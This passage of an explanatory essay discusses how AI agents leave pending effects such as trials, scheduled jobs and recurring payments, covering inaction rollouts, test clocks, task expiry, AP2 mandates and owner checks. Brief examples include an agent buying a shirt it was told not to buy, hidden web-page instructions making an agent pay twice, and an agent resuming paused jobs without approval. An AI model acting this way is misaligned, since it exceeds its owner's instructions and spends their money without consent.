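An inaction rollout assumes that the agent does nothing more. Lindner and colleagues object that this misjudges actions that belong to a sequence. An agent that jumps would normally prepare to land, but in the rollout it cannot. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next. If the campaign agent intends to cancel the trial on day 13, the inaction rollout shows a first-year cost of $240, while a rollout of the agent's real plan shows $0.

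For an agent that works in sessions, though, the inaction rollout is often more accurate. The campaign session ends on 1 March, and unless something restarts the agent, nobody will cancel the trial on 14 March as planned. The agent's intention to cancel therefore should not count, but a scheduled cancellation job should, because the scheduler will run it whether or not the session is open. If that job had a 90% chance of working, the expected cost in the first year would be $24.

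So "doing nothing" has to mean that this session takes no further action but everything it has already scheduled still runs, including the Monday summary, even though a model will choose what to do.

The same definition deals with another of Lindner and colleagues' objections, that doing nothing is not always safe. An agent driving a car on a motorway would crash if it stopped acting, so the crash becomes part of the baseline and other harm looks small beside it. This is a serious problem during a task, but at the end of a session the agent really does stop, and the owner needs to know if stopping causes a crash.

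The rollout also needs an assumption about the owner. The $240 is for an owner who never reacts. If the owner instead has the 18% monthly chance of an active decision that Einav and colleagues estimated, and always cancels when it comes up, the expected cost in the first year is

$$20 \times \frac{1-0.82^{12}}{0.18} \approx \$101$$

This is probably too low for a subscription the owner does not know about. The $240 seems more useful for a warning anyway, because it is what the owner can expect to pay if they ignore the warning.

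The last choice is whether to run the comparison for each action or for the whole session. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A comparison at each step penalises the agent for opening the door, because the vase breaks in the rollout. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted gives it a reason to close the door.

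The design tool is like the door. The agent may need the trial to finish the campaign, but it doesn't need the paid plan afterwards. Comparing the whole session with no session would show a difference of $240 if the agent leaves the trial running, and no difference if it cancels before it reports. This comparison is better for finding unreported effects. It brings back the risk that the agent will undo its own useful work, as with the rescued vase, but only if someone trains or rewards the agent on the result. An owner who just wants a list of differences doesn't create that incentive.

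### Running clocks and copies forward

Krakovna and colleagues ran their experiments in tiny grid worlds, with a program that could predict exactly what would happen after any action. Nobody has such a program for a shop and its suppliers, but we can still simulate parts of that system.

Billing is the best developed example. Merchants who use Stripe can create a test clock, a simulated date they can move forward in a sandbox (a test account). Stripe's *Test your Billing integration* works through a 7-day trial that starts on 1 January. Moving the clock to 5 January triggers the notice that the trial is about to end, moving it to 8 January leads to the first payment, and moving it to 8 February triggers the first renewal.

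A developer could use this to test an agent by having it sign up for a trial in a mock shop that bills through the sandbox. After the agent finished its task, the developer would move the clock forward a year and see what the customer had paid, which a test that ends with the task cannot show. According to Stripe's *API and advanced usage*, the clock can move at most two billing periods at a time, so a year of monthly payments takes at least six steps. It can't move backwards, and Stripe deletes each simulation after 30 days.

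Such a test can give wrong results in several ways. A renewal invoice stays a draft for about an hour of simulated time, so a developer who stops the clock exactly at the renewal will find it unpaid. Stripe does not collect bank debits while the clock is moving, so a subscription whose payments will fail can still show no problem at the simulated date. Stripe's general lists also leave out anything a test clock created, unless the request specifies something like the customer or the clock. A developer who lists all invoices before and after a simulated year of payments would therefore find no new ones.

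Another option is to shorten the trial to a few minutes, but Stripe warns that such a short trial can end before the company's background processes detect it. The reminder might then never go out, although it would in a real 14-day trial.

Test clocks exist only in sandboxes. Neither the shop nor the merchant can move the real trial forward to see what it will do.

For jobs on the shop's own server, a tester can change the computer's date. However, according to *cron(8)*, cron treats a jump of more than three hours as a clock correction and does not make up the jobs in between. A tester who moves the date from 1 March to 9 March will see none of the exports that should have run that week. It works better to set the clock to 2:29 on each night, wait for the job to start and finish, and then jump to the next night. If the photo loop waits with `sleep 86400`, changing the date does not shorten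 the wait, because `sleep` measures elapsed time.

Changing the date usually requires a separate virtual machine, because containers, which are lighter and more common for testing agents, share the clock of the machine they run on. Linux can give a group of processes its own version of some clocks, but not the calendar clock, which the developers left out to avoid added complexity, according to *time_namespaces(7)*. The `faketime` tool can show a false date to a single program. It fails with some kinds of program, according to Debian, and speeding up the clock may not work properly for other programs that the first one starts.

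Running two copies of the server is the closest practical equivalent to a pair of inaction rollouts. The tester saves one copy before the session and one after it, moves both forward to 31 December in the same steps, and compares them. This can find effects that no list of schedulers would show. For example, the extra command in `backup.sh` would delete photos only in the copy saved after the session.

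Both copies need the same inputs. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If this happened in only one of the two runs, the agent would get the blame for it or the credit for preventing it. The paper leaves open how to keep the inputs the same outside a simulation. For a server, a tester could record a month of orders and replay them to both copies, but any order that depended on the campaign would be missing.

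The tester has to keep the copies from reaching the outside world by replacing the mail provider, the chat service and the merchants with stand-ins that record what each copy tries to send. Otherwise the copies could send the email to 400 customers a week early, or post 44 Monday summaries to the owner's chat in one afternoon. Many real connections would fail anyway, because security certificates and logins expire and a machine whose clock is set to December will reject them. The tester also has to simulate visits to a quiet WordPress site to set off its scheduled posts.

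These stand-ins limit what the method can find. A stand-in for the design tool's merchant would charge $20 on 15 March only if the tester had written that rule into it, which would require already knowing about the trial. A simulated Monday can also miss an effect, because the model may leave the sales database unchanged in that run but change it on a real Monday.

Copying and replaying a server after a single session would be too much work for most small shops. It makes more sense for a company that sells an agent to thousands of shops and can test it before release. A small shop can list its scheduled jobs before and after the session in seconds, then use the agent's log of where it entered the card number to find merchants that don't appear in those lists.

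## Expiry dates, spending limits and follow-up checks

Any search for pending effects will miss some, and an owner can forget an effect that the agent reported in full. Limits set in advance help in both cases, because they work even if nobody is paying attention.

### Tasks that expire on their own

According to Anthropic, a recurring task in a Claude Code session runs one last time when it reaches its seven-day limit, then deletes itself. If the campaign agent had stored the Monday summary as a session task and the owner had left the session open, the summary would have run on 2 March and once more about a week later, instead of 43 or 44 times by the end of the year. To keep a task longer, a user has to cancel and recreate it before it expires, or use a desktop or cloud task.

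Self-paced loops have a second limit, because Claude has to schedule each new round. If Claude finishes a round without scheduling another or stopping the loop, Claude Code starts one more about 20 minutes later. If Claude doesn't schedule another during that round either, Claude Code ends the loop.

Expiry by default is an old idea in distributed systems, where several computers share data or work. In 1989 Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed "leases" for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. The server promised to ask these computers before it changed a file. Each promise expired at a set time so that the server wouldn't wait forever for an answer from a computer that had crashed. Home routers also lease network addresses to devices for a limited period. A device normally asks to renew its lease halfway through, which leaves time to try again if the first request fails.

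A crashed computer stops renewing its leases, but a scheduled prompt keeps running after its purpose has gone. If the prompt told Claude to recreate the task every six days, the seven-day limit might never take effect. Renewal should depend on something that changes when nobody needs the job any more. The Monday summary's renewal could depend on the owner confirming that they still want it, or on someone having opened at least one of the last four summaries.

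Many schedulers set no expiry. Recurring jobs in Hermes run until someone removes them, unless they have a repeat count. With `repeat=10`, the Monday summary would stop after ten scheduled runs. According to Nous Research, manual runs and automatic retries after a network failure do not count toward the limit, so the job could start more than ten times.

### When stopping does the harm

An expiry date would be a bad idea for the shop's nightly backup. If the backup expires after a week, nobody sees an error because no run fails. The owner may only find out in June, when the disk breaks and the newest copy is from March. An expiry date on an insurance payment could be worse, because a missed payment can end the policy, and a fire the following month could cost more than years of forgotten subscriptions.

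Whether expiry is a good default depends on how likely it is that someone still wants a job that nobody has renewed. Let *q* be that probability, *H* the expected loss if a wanted job stops, and *C* the cost if an unwanted job continues. Expiry does less harm on average when

$$qH < (1-q)C, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose an unwanted backup would waste $5 of storage, while losing a wanted one has an expected cost of $200. Expiry is better only if *q*, the chance that the owner still wants the backup, is below 2.4%. For the design tool, an unwanted plan costs $240 in the first year, and losing a wanted one might cause $20 worth of inconvenience, so expiry is better even if the owner still wants the tool nine times out of ten. These figures are invented, but only large errors in them would reverse either result.

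A backup can instead have a review date, when the scheduler prompts someone to decide whether to keep it running. If that person doesn't answer, the backup continues and the scheduler prompts a second person.

### Limits on the number of jobs

A Claude Code session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks. This limit protects against an agent that keeps adding tasks, but it does little about a single expensive or harmful one. It applies to each session separately, so an agent that works in several sessions can have more than 50 tasks in total.

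By default, Hermes doesn't let scheduled runs create jobs, which addresses runaway scheduling more directly. Without this ban, if a Monday summary job copied itself once a week and every copy did the same, there would be 1,024 jobs after ten weeks. A cap of 50 jobs would stop the growth in the sixth week, while the ban would prevent the first copy.

The rule covers only Hermes's own scheduling tool. A scheduled run that can use a terminal could still add a line to the machine's crontab. The owner can prevent this by restricting a job to certain tools, such as web search and files.

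If something has already gone wrong, an owner can use `hermes pause` to stop all new scheduled runs at once. Runs in progress continue, and overdue jobs run after `hermes resume`. An owner who pauses everything because of one faulty job should therefore remove that job before resuming.

### Open and closed mandates in AP2

None of these rules limits what an agent can spend. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, limits spending through mandates, which are signed permissions that payment companies can check. Google has since released version 0.2, the latest, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its login standards.

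An open mandate sets limits on future purchases without naming a particular one. A closed mandate approves one purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how an agent uses them when the user is absent:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate, and the user approves it on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The open mandate includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
3. Later, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs the final order.
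4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that order and sends both mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet.
5. The provider checks the closed mandate against the limits in the open one. If it passes, the provider issues a payment token, and the agent sends this to the merchant.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* contains the limits on payment, some of which require a record of earlier payments. The merchant receives a separate pair of mandates covering what the agent may buy.

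| Limit | The payment passes if | Needs a record of earlier payments? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | it is between the minimum and maximum, in the right currency | no |
| Execution date | its date is within the permitted window | no |
| Allowed payees | the merchant is on the list | no |
| Recurrence | enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within the limit | yes |
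| Budget | this amount plus all earlier amounts is no more than the maximum | yes |

AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but its example is `100.50`, which looks like dollars. The budget example is `1000.00`. If a program writes a $240 budget as 24000 cents and the provider reads dollars, the agent can spend up to $24,000. If the program writes dollars and the provider reads cents, the mistake would probably be noticed sooner, because the provider would refuse the first payment.

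AP2 also doesn't define how many days must separate two "monthly" payments. Someone who pays on 31 January and 28 February has waited only 28 days, and a provider that expects 30 would refuse the second payment.

### A monthly payment with a $240 budget

Suppose the design tool's merchant accepts AP2 and the agent presents each payment. The owner allows monthly payments, at most 12 of them, each up to $25, with a total budget of $240. In AP2's format, with the budget in dollars as in its example, the limits are:

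`{"type": "payment.agent_recurrence", "frequency": "MONTHLY", "max_occurrences": 12}`

`{"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 2500}`

`{"type": "payment.budget", "currency": "USD", "max": 240.00}`

For a constant price *p* of up to $25, the number of approved payments is

$$n = \min\left(12,\ \left\lfloor \frac{240}{p} \right\rfloor\right)$$

At $22 a month, ten payments come to $220. The provider refuses the eleventh because it would bring the total to $242, which is over the spending limit.

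| Monthly price | Payments approved | Total paid | First refused payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 12 | $240 | 15 March 2027 |
| $22 | 10 | $220 | 15 January 2027 |
| $20, rising to $25 in September | 10 | $220 | 15 January 2027 |
| $25 | 9 | $225 | 15 December 2026 |
| $26 | 0 | $0 | 15 March 2026 |

The $25 limit does not block payments after the September price rise. An owner who wants to hear about any increase can set the maximum at $20, so that the first higher payment fails.

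The limit of 12 is ambiguous too. AP2 requires the maximum to be greater than or equal to "the current occurrences", but doesn't specify whether these include the payment under review. If they don't, a thirteenth payment could pass. The budget would prevent that if each payment were $20, but thirteen payments of $15 would total $195, which is within the budget.

An eleventh payment can be refused for exceeding a limit only if the ten before it were recorded. AP2 requires the credential provider, and the card network where it takes part, to check every limit with ordinary software. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent is also supposed to narrow the open mandate after each receipt. The agent's own count is not enough, because AP2 treats every language model as a possible attacker. Hidden instructions on a web page, for example, might cause the agent to pay twice.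 If a provider cannot check a limit, it can return an error, and the user may then be asked to approve the purchase directly.

AP2 does not describe a count of payments shared between providers. If the mandate allows two cards from different providers, and each provider counts only its own payments, the agent could spend $240 on each card.

EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, published a draft framework on 1 September 2026 that might fix this. According to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026), the draft proposes "Intent Services" that would let payment companies register what a consumer permitted and check it later. The shared service could also track a mandate's status, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. The draft does not yet require anything of merchants.

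### A short expiry or a year of payments

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends giving an open mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. Its example mandate lasts one hour. A mandate that the owner signs on 1 March for 12 monthly payments has to last at least 351 days, until 15 February 2027.

Another rule is even harder to combine with recurring payments. After presenting an open mandate, the agent may not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the merchant or provider rejected the previous one. This prevents an agent from using one permission for several purchases. Taken literally, it also means that a successful monthly payment in March blocks the one due in April. The rule is presumably meant only for one-time purchases, but AP2 doesn't include that limit.

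AP2 also does not let an agent split one open checkout mandate, which is the mandate for the merchant, across several orders. It leaves this to future extensions because of the risk of duplicates. Version 0.2 therefore includes a recurrence limit for payments without fully explaining how recurring orders work.

The owner could sign a new mandate every three months, each limited to three payments and $75. This would leave less time for misuse but require four approvals a year. A single mandate for the year still caps the loss at $240 if the provider keeps the count correctly, and naming one merchant prevents the agent from spending the money elsewhere. For a small monthly payment, the single mandate seems good enough.

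A long mandate can also conflict with a later instruction. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent with standing permission to use a retailer's checkout. The user asks it to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer sees only the valid permission. Similarly, if the shop's owner told the agent in June to stop paying for the design tool, the provider would still approve July's payment unless someone had withdrawn the mandate or told the provider. AP2 recommends that agents give users a way to manage active mandates and notify them of activity.

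### Payments that the merchant starts

AP2's limits apply when an agent presents a payment. When the merchant that sells the design tool charges a saved card on 15 March, no agent presents the payment, so the provider has no mandate to check. The first version of AP2 left recurring payments and subscriptions to later work. Version 0.2 added recurring payments by agents but does not appear to set rules for renewals started by merchants.

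If the agent has to make each monthly payment itself, the subscription ends when the agent stops running, so an owner who forgets about it stops paying. But the payment then depends on a scheduled job, and a server failure on the day it is due could interrupt a service the owner needs.

Other designs let the seller decide when to charge but limit how much it can take. In MPP's *Subscription*, part of a protocol that lets programs pay for online services, the customer authorises a fixed amount once, and the seller can collect it at most once per billing period. A seller with permission for $20 a month would presumably need new permission to charge $25. Google Pay lets merchants state the terms of later charges, including subscriptions and automatic top-ups, at the time of purchase. Google presents this as a way to inform users, not as a spending cap.

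Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is closer to AP2. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how a user gives permission, while Verifiable Intent provides evidence of that permission for banks, networks and merchants to check. It supports limits on payees, amounts, budgets and recurrence, according to a technical draft by Borthwick. Mastercard has published the specification for others to use.

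Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly deals with identity. According to Visa, the agent signs its requests, and the merchant checks the signature to confirm that they came from a trusted agent and that nobody has altered them. The signature does not show whether the agent's owner can afford the purchase or still wants it.

For the design tool, a card with its own limit would be more useful than any of these, because the bank that issued the card checks each charge no matter who starts it. Some banks and payment companies offer virtual cards, which are separate card numbers with their own rules. The payments company Eco lists spending limits, time windows, permitted merchants and single use among the controls. A virtual card with a $1 limit could start the free trial and block the $20 charge.

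A merchant may refuse a virtual card, or use up a single-use one with a small test charge. If the card blocks a payment, the merchant may still claim the money, as with a blocked direct debit. A card limit is therefore best as a backup in case a cancellation fails, not as a replacement for cancelling.

### Checks before and after the deadline

The campaign record names the owner as the person responsible for all five items. The owner could put these dates in a calendar:

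| Date | What to check |
|---|---|
| Friday 6 March | whether the email and post are still correct |
| Sunday 8 March, afternoon | whether both went out |
| Wednesday 11 March | whether to keep the design tool |
| Friday 13 March | whether the merchant has confirmed any cancellation |
| Wednesday 18 March | whether the card shows a charge |
| Monday 1 June | whether anyone still uses the export and the summary |

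The check on 11 March leaves two days to deal with a lost password or a broken cancellation page. The check on 18 March is necessary because a confirmation can be wrong or apply to a different account.

Before reporting a cancellation, an agent should look up the item again in the scheduler. In Hermes, pausing a job prevents future runs but does not stop one in progress. Removing the job also stops the current run. An owner who pauses the Monday summary mid-run at 8:01 could still receive a message from it at 8:05.

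Reminders are pending effects too, and they can fail. The Hermes option `--catch-up on` is useful for a reminder to cancel a trial, because it makes a one-time job that missed its two-minute grace period run late instead of never. A second reminder helps only if it doesn't depend on the same things as the first. If each fails 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail 0.25% of the time. If both run on the same server, or go to a mailbox nobody reads, the second adds almost no protection.

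Hermes can check its own jobs with `hermes cron doctor`, which reports failed runs, failed deliveries and jobs more than 15 minutes overdue. The shop should start this check from another scheduler, preferably on another machine, because a Hermes job would stop whenever Hermes stopped.

People learn to ignore repeated alerts. Hermes reports a recurring error once and then reminds the user at most once every six hours. After three failures in a row, it suggests fixing, pausing or removing the job. For some configuration errors it sends only one alert, so a user who misses it may not hear about the problem again.

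The checking eventually has to end with a person or a safe default. The shop could send a signal to an outside service after every export, and the service would alert the owner if a signal didn't arrive on time. If that service fails too, the owner could still notice that no new export has appeared on the first of the month. For the trial, a cancellation the merchant has already confirmed is safer than any number of reminders.

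### When the responsible person leaves

Suppose a marketing manager had run the campaign and left the shop in June. If the owner closed the manager's accounts, any Claude cloud tasks in them would probably stop. The nightly export would continue because it runs under the server account `shop`. The design tool would keep charging the shop's card, but notices of price rises might go to the manager's closed mailbox.

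Before closing the accounts, the owner should search the pending-effects record for the manager's name and decide whether to transfer or cancel each item. A transfer has to include the login and the address for notices, and any mandate the manager signed needs replacing. The new person should agree to take on the item, because changing the name in the record does not mean that anyone is checking the item.

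Companies could make this part of their usual procedure for departing staff. Someone who changes jobs within the company is a harder case, as in the tianpan.co story about a weekly reminder, because their accounts still work and nothing prompts a handover. A review every few months would catch this, and so would requiring a new owner for each entry whenever its current owner changes teams.

### Asking first, cancelling at once or asking again

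An agent could ask the owner before it starts the trial. The owner would then know the price and might prefer a free tool. Hermes supports something similar for scheduled jobs, which an agent can create in a paused state to await approval. If the owner never replies, the job does not run on its schedule. But the agent can also resume jobs with its own tool, so the pause does not stop an agent that doesn't wait for approval.

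The agent may have to stop after each question until the owner answers. If it asked about all five parts of the campaign, the owner might start approving without reading. It makes more sense to ask only about effects that the owner did not request and that cost money or have no end date. In this campaign, only the trial meets those conditions. An owner who considers the question carefully on 1 March could still approve the trial and then forget to cancel it.

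The agent could also cancel the trial right after starting it. If the merchant lets a cancelled trial run to its last day, the shop could use the tool for two weeks without owing anything, and nobody would need to remember to cancel later.

Other merchants end access immediately, and the campaign's designs could disappear with the account. The agent should read the cancellation terms before it clicks, and download any finished work. If the terms are unclear, asking the owner first is safer. The owner may also be surprised when a tool they have started to rely on stops working on 15 March. The agent could prevent most of that surprise by writing in its report, "I have cancelled the trial, so the tool will stop on 15 March unless you reactivate it."

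Periodic renewal of consent treats the owner's permission like a lease, which ends unless it is renewed. If the shop had to renew its consent to the design tool by 1 June and every three months after that, an owner who had forgotten the tool would pay at most $60 before the subscription ended, instead of $240 in the first year.

The main objection is the number of questions. The owner of a shop with 20 subscriptions would get 80 requests a year and might eventually confirm them all by habit. Combining them into one list every three months would reduce this to four sessions a year. The list could show when someone last used each service, which would make a careless "yes" less likely. If the owner doesn't answer about insurance or backups, the agent should keep them running and contact someone else rather than treat the silence as a refusal.
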